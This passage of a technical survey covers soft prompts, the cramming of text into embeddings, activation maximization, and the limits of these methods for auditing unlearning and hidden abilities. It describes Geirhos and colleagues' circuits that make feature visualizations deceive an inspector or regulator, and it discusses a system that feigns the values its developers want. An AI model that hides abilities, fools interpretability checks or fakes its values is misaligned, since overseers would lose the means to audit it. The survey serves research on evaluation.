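Unpredictable tokens needed more updates. Across the Llama texts, the number of updates for a token had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the number of bits of information about it that the frozen model lacked without the vector. This fits Kuratov and colleagues' finding that the limit on how much text a vector can reproduce depends more on bits than on tokens, since the vector has to supply the information the model cannot predict.

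Very different vectors can reproduce the same text. Tarasov and colleagues started from identical values and changed only the learning rate, and the finished vectors were about 1.5 times as far from each other as from their common starting point. Kuratov and colleagues used different random starts and found that two vectors for the same text were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. Every straight line they checked between two vectors for the same text passed through points that gave errors. When Tarasov and colleagues changed part of one text to lower case, which barely affects its meaning, the search took a markedly different path from there on. These results suggest that the vectors encode a particular string of tokens for a particular model rather than the text's meaning.

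Tarasov and colleagues also tested whether the model could use a crammed text. For each question in HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short passage, they crammed the passage into a vector and put that vector in front of the original passage. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8% (random guessing would give 25%), whereas a vector that acted like a second copy of the passage should have done little harm. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 43.3%.

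They then used MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with five solved examples before each question. Here the model has to write its answer.

| What the added vector was | Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| No vector | 63.2% |
| Random vector | 62.7% |
| Solved examples, crammed | 48.1% |
| Solved examples and question, crammed | 0% |

In the last case, none of the responses contained an answer that the team's program could read. The random vector shows that an unfamiliar input does not by itself cause the collapse. However, a crammed vector is trained to make the model write out a text from the beginning, so the model may have started reciting the exam instead of answering it. The comparison cannot rule this out, because a random vector has no such effect. The results show that a vector can reproduce a text perfectly and be of little use for anything else. But the training loss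 never rewarded usefulness, and a different loss might produce vectors that reproduce a text and are also useful for other tasks.

### Where the damage happens

The crammed vector receives 20% to 60% of the total attention in some layers. To test whether this causes the damage, the team blocked the other positions from attending to the vector in chosen layers of Llama-3.1-8B and changed nothing else.

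Blocking a single early layer sharply reduced reproduction accuracy but, if anything, slightly raised HellaSwag accuracy. Blocking a single late layer changed neither, although the late layers attended to the vector most. The team then blocked increasing numbers of layers, starting from either the first or the last. When they started from the first, HellaSwag accuracy returned to normal after only a few layers, while the model gradually lost the ability to reproduce the text. When they started from the last, HellaSwag accuracy stayed low until they reached the early layers. Two smaller models, Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B, showed the same pattern.

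The vector therefore affects the model, in both useful and harmful ways, mainly in the early layers. Later layers work with values that the prompt has already shifted, whether or not they still attend to it, so researchers can't identify the layers where a soft prompt matters from high attention alone.

Later layers still help turn the vector into text. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained what was left. One layer could reproduce 97 tokens from a vector, four layers could reproduce 400, and the complete 32-layer model could reproduce 1,438.

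### Hundreds of tokens in one step

In cramming, the model still writes one token after another, so the text it has already produced helps it to continue. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed this help. They trained two vectors, $e$ and $m$, and gave the frozen model the sequence

$$[e, m, m, \dots, m]$$

with as many vectors as the text has tokens. The model ran once and had to predict a different token of the text at each position. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 724 tokens of natural text, or 512 tokens of random words, with at least 99% accuracy. Since the model never receives its own output, early errors cannot spread here.

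With a single repeated vector, the method failed even on two-token texts, reaching 45% accuracy. Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest that the model may need a separate vector to absorb surplus attention. A simpler explanation is that Llama uses a token's position only to calculate attention scores. If all the input vectors are identical, their value vectors are identical too, and any weighted average of them equals that same value vector. Every position then produces the same output in every layer, so the model can only repeat one token, which gets half of a two-token text right. If the first vector is different, the share of attention it receives can vary from position to position, and so can the output.

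One of the two vectors can be the same for many texts. When 256 texts of 256 tokens each shared $m$ or $e$, the best of ten random starts still reached an accuracy of 99% or more, though the average start reached only 83% to 86%. A single vector can therefore hold nearly everything specific to a text, while the other presumably serves as an instruction for using it.

These vectors carried some information about a text's context. The team had a model write several continuations of the same passage and trained vectors to reproduce them. Vectors for continuations of the same passage were closer together than vectors for continuations of different passages, even when the pairs of texts were equally similar. A gently curved path also connected two vectors for the same text, and vectors along that path still reproduced it. The vectors are thus not arbitrary codes, although the model was never trained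 on anything like a long row of identical vectors that stand for different words.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

If a soft prompt can encode hundreds of tokens of text, using one to make a model produce a sentence does not show that the sentence was stored in the model. This became a practical problem in research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers had used soft prompts to recover the supposedly removed information and took their success as a sign that the model still contained it.

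In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked this reasoning with TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, which a model cannot know unless it has been trained on them. They compared models that had never been trained on the facts, models that had, and models that had been trained on them and then put through one of seven unlearning methods. The table gives the average number of learned vectors needed to produce the correct answer.

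| Model | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the facts | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the facts | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

None of the differences were statistically significant. The numbers varied so much between questions that a small difference could have gone undetected, but the comparison clearly cannot show whether a particular model has learned a particular fact.

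The team then replaced the facts with strings of random characters. One vector was enough to reproduce more than 150 characters, which is longer than any text in TOFU, and ten vectors were enough for more than 400. Each character was one of 94 and so carries about 6.6 bits. The total for 150 characters is about 980 bits, well below the 4,500 bits that one vector supplied to a model of similar size in Kuratov and colleagues' experiments.

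Training a vector to produce a sentence requires knowing the sentence already, and the training can put that sentence into the vector. Chen and colleagues also tried to tell from the trained vectors whether a model had seen the facts. They trained a classifier on vectors from the untouched models and from the models trained on the facts, but it did not generalize to the unlearned models.

This does not show that the unlearning worked. Chen and colleagues note that most of the unlearning methods fail when a question is just rephrased. A rephrased question that does not contain the answer gives better evidence that the model still knows it than a soft prompt trained on that answer does.

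### Facts from models that know nothing

The same doubt came up earlier in research on how many facts a language model has learned. Researchers usually have the model fill in a blank, as in "The capital of France is ___". Better wording gets more correct answers, so they began to optimize the prompts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, trained continuous prompts on one set of facts and tested them on another. The prompts retrieved an additional 6.4% of the facts in LAMA, a standard collection. To check whether the answers came from the model or from the prompts' training data, the team also ran the test on models with random weights as a control.

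*Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, reports that optimized prompts can get correct answers even from untrained models, which have learned no facts. This can happen when some answers are common. Suppose a fifth of the people in the facts used to optimize the prompt were born in London. A prompt that makes any model answer "London" every time will then be right for about a fifth of new people from the same collection. So even a test on new facts can overstate what the model has learned.

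Cramming does not need a fully trained model either. Tarasov and colleagues replaced the weights in every layer of SmolLM2-1.7B with random numbers and kept only its trained embedding table and output matrix. One vector could still make the model reproduce 148 tokens, compared with 335 in the trained model. When they randomized only the output matrix, the number fell to 34, so a completely untrained model might reproduce far fewer. But much of the capacity evidently comes from the architecture and the search rather than from what the layers have learned.

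### Counting the vectors that a behavior needs

Instead of asking only whether a soft prompt can produce a behavior, one can ask how large the prompt has to be. In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, the independent researcher Ross Nordby calls this the conditional distance between a model and a behavior. If $\mathbf{L}(M, D, n)$ is the loss of model $M$ on task $D$ with the best prompt of $n$ vectors, and $T$ is the loss that counts as success, the distance is

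$$\mathbf{C}(M, D, T) = \min\{\, n \mid \mathbf{L}(M, D, n) \le T \,\}$$

A behavior that needs one vector is "natural" to the model, one that needs hundreds is distant, and one that no prompt produces may be impossible to produce with any input. When $T$ has no obvious value, Nordby looks for the point where one more vector lowers the loss by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, and calls this conditional saturation.

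The proposal is meant for safety testing, where a model might hide a dangerous ability. Hiding it from a soft prompt would be hard, because gradient descent works directly on the model's internal calculations. Nordby tried the method on small models from the Pythia family and measured the loss (lower is better, and zero is perfect) on data that the prompts were not trained on.

| Task (model parameters) | No prompt | 1 vector | 4 vectors | 16 vectors | 64 vectors |
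|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one token (410M) | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat nine tokens (410M) | 15.5 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Predict the token eight places ahead (410M) | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Find a path on a grid (410M) | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict chess moves (160M) | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Continue ordinary text (410M) | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

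One or a few vectors were enough to make a model repeat a single token. Soft prompts did not improve the models' predictions of ordinary text, the task they were trained for, so there was no sign that the models were performing below their ability. In another test, 64 vectors undid much of the effect of chat training on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. When both the chat model and its predecessor were given this kind of prompt, the gap between their losses on ordinary text fell from 0.0245 to 0.0087.

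On chess, the loss kept falling up to a much larger number of vectors. It stopped falling at around 512 for a 70-million-parameter model and was still falling slightly at 1,024 for the 160-million-parameter model. Yet even the best version struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suspects that the prompts combined unrelated mechanisms that improved superficial features, such as the format of the moves. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that a prompt has uncovered an ability.

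The number of vectors needed also depends on how well the training works. On the grid task, 16 vectors did better than 64, which should be impossible with perfect training, because the larger prompt could do everything the smaller one does. Nordby had one graphics card and could not train most of the prompts to the end. The cramming results show the same problem. Kuratov and colleagues got Pythia-410M to reproduce 96 tokens from one vector, but in Nordby's test, one vector could not get this model to repeat nine tokens reliably. The tasks differ, since Nordby's prompt had to work in the middle of many different texts and keep the repetition going. Still, comparing two models by the number of vectors they need requires training the prompts in the same way and for long enough.

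Needing only a few soft prompt vectors to produce a behavior does not show that the behavior is natural to a model. Chen and colleagues needed only one vector to reproduce 150 random characters. The number of vectors is more informative when the task has many different inputs and the prompt cannot simply contain the answers.

### Controls for testing what a model knows

The most useful control is a test on new inputs, because a prompt trained on one set of questions cannot have stored the specific answers to another. The answers should also be hard to guess from their frequency. Training a prompt in the same way on an untrained model shows how much guessing alone achieves. In Nordby's grid task, a model has to find its way across boards that were not in the training data, so a stored list of routes would not be enough. The prompt could still teach the model something general about the task,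 although the experiments with prefixes suggest that prompts are poor at adding new skills.

When a test has to use a single known sentence, random strings of the same length provide a baseline. If they are just as easy to produce, success with the sentence is no evidence that the model contributed to its content. Even if the sentence is easier, this may only be because it is ordinary English, since predictable tokens take fewer updates. A fairer comparison would use equally plausible false sentences, such as a statement of an author's birthplace with the city changed. If the true sentence consistently needs fewer vectors or updates than the false ones, the model probably contributes some of the information.

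A prompt's limited size can also rule out the possibility that it stores all the answers. Suppose a prompt makes a model answer 50,000 questions correctly, each with four equally likely options. The answers contain 100,000 bits, more than the 65,536 bits in one of Llama-3.1-8B's vectors, so a one-vector prompt could not hold them all, even if it was trained on every question. The answers to 100 such questions contain only 200 bits, which would fit. The 4,500 to 4,900 bits measured in cramming would give a stricter limit, but better searches may raise that figure.

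An unlearning test could combine these controls. Researchers would train a soft prompt on some of the removed facts and test it on the held-out ones, then do the same with a model that never learned any of them. If the unlearned model produced many more of the held-out facts than the other model did, those facts would almost certainly have come from its weights. Failure would be less conclusive, because training might have missed a prompt that works.

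## Optimized text embeddings compared with optimized images

Prompt tuning keeps a model fixed and searches for an input that makes it perform a task. Since 2009, researchers who study image networks have run a closely related search, called activation maximization, usually to find out what a single unit in a network responds to. It often produces strange pictures, much as prompt tuning produces vectors that match no word. Because anyone can look at a picture, researchers noticed early how these results can mislead, and they found ways to make the pictures recognizable.

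### Gradient ascent on pixels

An image network receives a picture as a grid of numbers. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. Let $f(x)$ be the activation of a chosen unit when the network processes picture $x$. Activation maximization usually starts from random noise, leaves the network's weights alone, and repeats the step

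$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \nabla f(x)$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. Prompt tuning works in much the same way, except that it changes embeddings instead of pixels, and lowers a loss over many examples instead of raising one activation.

If the unit is the network's output for "lion", the search need not produce a picture that looks like a lion. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used gradient ascent and evolutionary search to make pictures that looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but that networks classified as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. $f$ has no term for resemblance to a photograph, and with 150,528 adjustable numbers there are many other ways to raise the activation. By the same arithmetic as for soft prompts near a word, a small change along the gradient has about $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ times the effect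 of a typical random change of the same length.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes how constraints on the search lead to recognizable pictures. One constraint penalizes differences between neighboring pixels. The squared differences add up to 3 for a row of four pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, but only 1 for 0, 0, 1, 1, so the penalty favors shapes over static. Another constraint shifts, rotates or resizes the picture slightly at random before each step. A finely tuned noise pattern stops activating a unit when it moves by a few pixels, but a picture of a feather can still activate it. Pictures made this way suggested that some units respond to stripes and others to textures or parts of objects.

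The constraints on optimized images come from people's knowledge of photographs. A recognizable picture therefore reflects that knowledge as well as the network, and it doesn't prove that the network processes the picture as it would a photograph.

### Units that respond to feathers and show donuts

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the two come apart completely. They began with a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. They then trained a classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a picture produced by activation maximization. This is an easy distinction, because the search starts at noise and never passes through anything that looks like a photograph. A new unit $A$ combines the three. With a constant $k$ larger than any activation, one can write the circuit as

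$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Take $D = 3$, $F = 8$ and $k = 100$. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so $B$ is 0, $C$ is 8, and $A$ has the same activation as the feather unit. During activation maximization, $E = 0$, so $B$ is 3 and $C$ is 0. The gradient then comes only from the donut unit, and the search draws a donut.

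Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, so that optimizing an image for one unit produced another unit's picture. They could also produce the Mona Lisa by replacing $D$ with a unit that had a fixed pattern built in. The network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the added classifier was right 99.49% of the time.

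Their other method, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that activation maximization usually drives a unit far beyond any activation that photographs cause. The team added filters that stay at zero for photographs and become active only beyond that range. Activation maximization then produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, and the network's accuracy did not change.

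The wayward prompts that Khashabi and colleagues trained are a similar demonstration, but with a frozen model and an altered input. The two also mislead for different reasons. The donut image does strongly activate the altered unit, and misleads only because photographs never use that part of the circuit. A test on ordinary inputs would expose the altered unit, because photographs of donuts would barely activate it. The nearest tokens of a wayward prompt mislead because they are not what the model received.

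Geirhos and colleagues imagine a startup that alters its network to get past a regulator, but they mainly wanted to know whether something similar happens in unaltered networks. For every layer of the original Inception-V1, they measured how similar the activations were for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a photograph and an optimized picture of the same class. They scaled the results so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and two photographs of different classes scored 0. In the first two thirds of the layers, the optimized pictures scored close to 0, so an optimized picture of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

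They conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images", and recommend it for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis. They tested only the last-layer units of one network, using one visualization method. But their result resembles what Trabucco and colleagues observed in text encoders, where a vector trained to mean "sombrero" but located near the embedding of "strawberry" was processed like the word "strawberry" until the late layers.

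The check would be easy to adapt to soft prompts. Two wordings of the same instruction would provide the upper reference point, and two unrelated instructions would provide the lower one. The soft prompt's internal activations would then get a score between them. Maher's comparison of a soft prompt's active features with those of the written instruction lacks these reference points, and a second wording of the instruction might also share only a few features with the first.

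### The same search on words

In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) applied activation maximization to text. They used Imaginet, a network trained on 566,435 image captions. One half predicts the next word of a caption, and the other half predicts visual features of the scene. When they optimized the embeddings without restricting them to those of real words, the results had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the closest word's embedding. Replacing each optimized embedding with its closest word produced phrases that activated the neurons less than phrases from real captions did.

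A method called the Gumbel-softmax trick worked better. At each position, the search adjusts a set of weights $p_v$, one for each word $v$ in the vocabulary, and the network receives the weighted average of the word embeddings. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Before averaging, the method transforms them:

$$p'_v = \frac{e^{(\log p_v + g_v)/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{(\log p_u + g_u)/\tau}}$$

The $g_v$ are random noise, and the temperature $\tau$ falls during the search. Without the noise, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 stay the same at $\tau = 1$ and become 0.98 and 0.02 at $\tau = 0.1$. The search can therefore start with blends of many words but must end with one word per position.

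The optimized phrases activated the neurons more strongly than the best caption phrases, and some revealed behavior that the captions did not. For the neuron that predicts the word "race", the best caption phrase was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The optimized phrase, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", reached 13.32 and showed that motorcycles activate the neuron too. Optimized phrases for the visual half rarely contained words like "the" or "under", which suggests that such words have little effect on it. A search through real captions could not have shown this, because they are full of such words. None of the optimized phrases is a sentence, but most have an obvious theme.

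Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) reported in *What does BERT dream of?* that the method was much less reliable on BERT. They started from sentences that already activated a neuron strongly, but the search often failed to increase the activation. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence quickly became gibberish.

Bäuerle and Wexler tracked two activations during each run, one for the blend of tokens and one for the text formed by taking the top token at each position. Early on, the blend could reach a high activation when the text did not, and the two converged only as the temperature fell. In one case they tested every word in the vocabulary at a single position and found that "hands" activated the neuron most. The search had given "hands" very little weight early on and ended up choosing among the fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated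 the neuron much. For another neuron the best word was "for", and the words closest to it in the embedding space had little effect. Gradient ascent depends on nearby inputs having similar effects, which is true very close to an embedding but not necessarily as far away as the nearest other token.

They had more success when they searched for an input that would reproduce all the activations of one layer for a known sentence. For early layers, the search recovered most of the sentence from a random start. For some later layers, it replaced certain words with related ones, such as "duties" with "interests" and "sites" with "venues". BERT and the search method were the same as before, so neither can fully explain the earlier poor results. To reproduce a layer, an input has to match hundreds of numbers at every position, which rules out most gibberish, while raising a single number rules out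 very little.

### Activation that words cannot reach

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, measured how much activation remains when the input has to be a word instead of an optimized vector. They optimized one input vector for each of 924 neurons, spread evenly over BERT's 12 layers, without constraining the vector to stay near words. They then tried each of the 30,522 vocabulary entries as the input and recorded the one that activated each neuron most.

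The optimized vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best words produced 1.28, or 3% as much. The team tried every word, so a poor search cannot explain this gap. Vector length explains little of it, because the optimized vectors were only 1.29 times as long as the word embeddings. But the comparison covers only single words, and a longer text might activate the neurons more strongly than any one word.

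The word nearest to the optimized vector was useless as a description. Their average cosine was 0.124, while a random vector of 768 numbers would have a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest of 30,522 words, by the same rough estimate as for the speech vectors. An average of 0.124 is also low compared with the cosines between BERT's words, since "sofa" has a cosine between 0.1 and 0.2 with about half of the vocabulary. For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word was not the word that activated the neuron most.

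Next, the team optimized vectors for groups of neurons. For each of 100 target words, they picked the neurons that the word activated most relative to the strongest activation any word could cause. Then they searched for a vector that maximized the group's average activation.

| Neurons optimized together | Activation from the optimized vector | Activation from the word | Word's share | Target word is the nearest word |
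|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best word for each neuron) | 42.5 | 1.28 | 3% | – |
| 10 | 8.94 | 1.07 | 12% | 0% |
| 100 | 2.40 | 0.87 | 36% | 48% |
| 250 | 1.48 | 0.77 | 52% | 67% |
| 450 | 1.16 | 0.69 | 60% | 65% |

With 250 neurons, the search returned the target word two times out of three, although nothing pulled the vector toward words. For "hilltop", the nearest words were "hilltop", "rooftop" and "horizon". The procedure is somewhat circular, as Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge, because they used the target word to choose which neurons to optimize. Still, together with the reconstructed sentences, the result shows that an unconstrained search can end near the right word when the target specifies enough of the model's internal state.

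An optimized vector can activate a neuron far more than any word does without being a more faithful interpretation of it. If no single word takes a neuron much above 1.3, its behavior at 42.5 may have nothing to do with its function when BERT reads text. The filters that Geirhos and colleagues added to ResNet-50 are an extreme case, since they have no effect until the activation leaves its normal range. Baeumel and colleagues call their optimized vectors "maximally faithful" interpretations of single neurons and argue that a word which achieves only 3% of the possible activation cannot be a faithful one, though they mention the possibility that their vectors are adversarial.

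Looking for real text that activates a neuron can also mislead. Baeumel and colleagues describe an earlier study of BERT in which the sentences that most activated a neuron suggested a clear concept in one dataset and an unrelated one in another.

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins optimized embeddings to find prompts that would make a GPT model produce a chosen word. They added a penalty on the distance to the nearest token so that the result could be converted to text. While examining how the token embeddings cluster, they found odd entries such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. When they asked some of OpenAI's models to repeat these strings, the models often produced something unrelated. The likely cause is that the strings were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but almost absent from the text used to train the models. Distance from the vocabulary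 is therefore only a rough guide to how unfamiliar a vector is, since training may not have prepared the model even for an embedding that is in the vocabulary.

Most later work searches over real tokens instead of continuous vectors. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, extended Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack method that uses gradients to decide which tokens to swap. Their version looks for prompts ranging from very fluent to very activating, where no other prompt it has found is better in both respects. It works for neurons, output scores and arbitrary directions in a model's internal space. *ContextBench* (2025) turned the search for fluent, strongly activating text into a standard benchmark, including for the features of sparse autoencoders.

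It is less clear that fluency helps people understand the result. *ADAPT* (2026) examined this by adding a penalty to GCG, which otherwise tends to mix languages, punctuation and word fragments. For a text $t$ of $n$ tokens, the search minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = -f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H\big(\mathrm{LLM}(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1}\big)$$

where $f(t)$ is the feature's activation and $H$ measures how surprising each token is to a language model. People then rated how clearly the optimized texts showed the pattern that the feature responds to. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. Patel and colleagues had a similar experience with hard prompts, whose perplexity fell without making them any easier to understand.

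### Why a picture is easier to judge than a vector

Any array of pixel values can be viewed as a picture, so if activation maximization returns static for "lion", a viewer sees at once that something has gone wrong. Displaying the result also barely changes it, since rounding each value to one of a screen's 256 levels moves it by at most 0.2% of the range. An embedding vector, however, has to be converted to a token before anyone can read it. Converting one of Baeumel and colleagues' vectors to its nearest word, at a cosine of 0.124, turns it by 83 degrees, nearly a right angle, so a person reads a different input from the one the search found.

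The constraints that make optimized images recognizable have no obvious equivalent for embeddings. Smoothness makes sense for images because neighboring pixels usually belong to the same object, but adjacent numbers in an embedding have no such relationship. Shifting an image keeps its content, but nobody knows of a general way to alter an embedding without changing its meaning.

Possible substitutes include requiring a normal length, real tokens, fluent text or weighted averages of words, but researchers have not agreed on any of these. Baeumel and colleagues tried pulling their vectors toward the region that words occupy, and saw early signs that it helped. Maher's practice of varying the sentence around a soft prompt during training may be the closest equivalent to randomly shifting an image. A vector that depends on one exact context would lose its effect when the sentence changes, just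 as a noise pattern does when the image moves.

Prompt tuning also has a natural stopping point, which activation maximization lacks. Let $s$ be the raw score that a model gives the correct token and $p$ the resulting probability. The usual loss, $-\log p$, changes with $s$ at the rate $-(1 - p)$. A small increase in $s$ lowers the loss by half that increase when $p$ is 0.5, but by only a hundredth of it when $p$ is 0.99, where the push on the soft prompt has almost disappeared. Maximizing $s$ itself, as Poerner and colleagues did for words like "race", gives the same push however high $s$ is.

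Percentages from searches that minimize a loss are therefore not comparable with percentages from searches that maximize an activation. A hard prompt that keeps 60% of a soft prompt's improvement in accuracy is noticeably worse for a user, while a word that produces 3% of the maximum activation found for a neuron may already activate it as strongly as anything in ordinary use. Minimizing a loss with a natural stopping point can still produce unusual vectors. Kim and colleagues found that textual inversion, which minimizes an error, produces vectors far longer than any word's.

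Vision-language models receive image patches as vectors that match no word. Their developers trained them on such vectors, so they are only partly comparable to models given soft prompts. However, *Are All Models Multimodal?* cites earlier work in which a frozen language model, trained only on text, wrote meaningful captions for pictures that reached it through a frozen image encoder and one trained matrix. The captions had to fit pictures that were not used to train the matrix, so the vectors could not have merely forced a fixed output. As with the speech adapters, a text-only model extracted detailed content from vectors of a kind it had never received in training.

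### Typical faces and the most face-like picture

A concept covers many inputs, and Geirhos and colleagues proved that knowing a function's optima guarantees little about its values at other inputs. Suppose a user knows only that a function has its lowest value, 0, at one input and its highest value, 1, at another. Guessing 0.5 for every other input is never wrong by more than 0.5, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if the user also knows that the function is a neural network or always increases. For example, $x^{20}$ and $1 - (1 - x)^{20}$ both rise from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, but at $x = 0.5$ the first is about 0.000001 and the second about 0.999999. The exceptions include straight lines in one variable, which two points determine. The theorem concerns guarantees, so an optimum may still be a helpful clue in practice.

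The same issue came up in a debate about whether AI systems can learn human values accurately. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, had argued that value is fragile. If a system's goals include everything people care about except avoiding boredom, for example, the future it prefers might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that this shows only what happens when a whole component is missing. A face without a nose doesn't look like a face either, but systems trained on photographs of faces don't leave out noses, and almost all the faces on a website of generated portraits look normal. Grace argued that a person listing human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face may forget the nose, but a network that learns from many examples makes smaller errors of a different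 kind.

Grace infers that if AI learned her values as well as it learns faces, it might carry them out better than she does. She makes an important exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its developers want, since its real goals could be almost anything.

Critics answered that a face generator is the wrong comparison because it produces typical faces, whereas a system that acts on learned values would look for outcomes that score highly. The proper counterpart is the picture that a network rates as most face-like, and they did not expect that picture to look human. Suppose a learned score is accurate except on one plan in a million, which it wrongly rates above all the good ones. Someone who picks a plan at random will almost never encounter the error, but a system that compares ten million plans will encounter about ten such errors and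 choose one of them. By the same reasoning, writing an excellent essay requires a judgment of quality that stays accurate when searching for high-scoring essays, not just the ability to produce ordinary ones.

Defenders of the analogy pointed out that modern generators do not work by maximizing a face score. One of them set a generator's random input to its most probable value and got a normal face. That is a fair reply to the claim that generators fail at their extremes, but it doesn't answer the critics, because the most probable input does not produce the picture with the highest face score. Even maximizing probability can give untypical results. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but nearly every sequence that actually occurs has around 600 heads.

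A better defense is that capable systems need not search for whatever most strongly activates their own concepts. People recognize potential friends without wanting to find the being that would trigger that recognition most strongly, and such a being might well be grotesque. Elsewhere in her essay, Grace argues that useful AI systems may act on goals in familiar ways without maximizing anything consistently. Her analogy is strongest for such systems. The critics have the stronger argument when a system compares huge numbers of plans by a learned score.

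Two further objections concern the analogy. Some critics said they had never doubted that an advanced system would learn what people value, but did doubt that it would act on those values. Another noted that people are excellent at judging faces but poor at judging which futures are good, so the examples a system learns values from may contain mistakes that examples of faces do not.

The results on optimized inputs partly support both Grace and her critics. They support Grace because a strange maximum does not show that a network has the wrong concept on ordinary inputs, and her critics because good performance on those inputs does not guarantee a sensible maximum. In the altered ResNet-50, for example, hundreds of units had nearly the same absurd optimum, but the network's accuracy was unchanged.

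Soft prompts bear on the debate less directly than fooling images do. A network that labels static as a lion is wrong, but a model that sorts film reviews using an unreadable soft prompt gives correct answers, and the only mistake is in reading the prompt as words. Prompt tuning also fits many examples instead of maximizing one score, so in this respect it is closer to training a face generator than to searching for the most face-like picture. An AI system choosing a plan must pick from real actions, so text made of real tokens is a closer comparison than arbitrary vectors. But unconstrained searches over tokens often return gibberish too, so the critics' worry does not depend on inputs outside the vocabulary.

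Hewitt and colleagues' new word for wrong answers is closer to what the critics have in mind, because gibberish received a higher wrongness rating than real wrong answers, although nobody had optimized for the rating. A deliberate test would train one soft prompt to imitate, for example, responses that people consider kind, and another to get the highest possible kindness rating from a second model. If people preferred the first prompt's responses even though the second's had much higher ratings, the experiment would show that the second model's learned concept of kindness works for typical responses but fails when a prompt is optimized for its rating.
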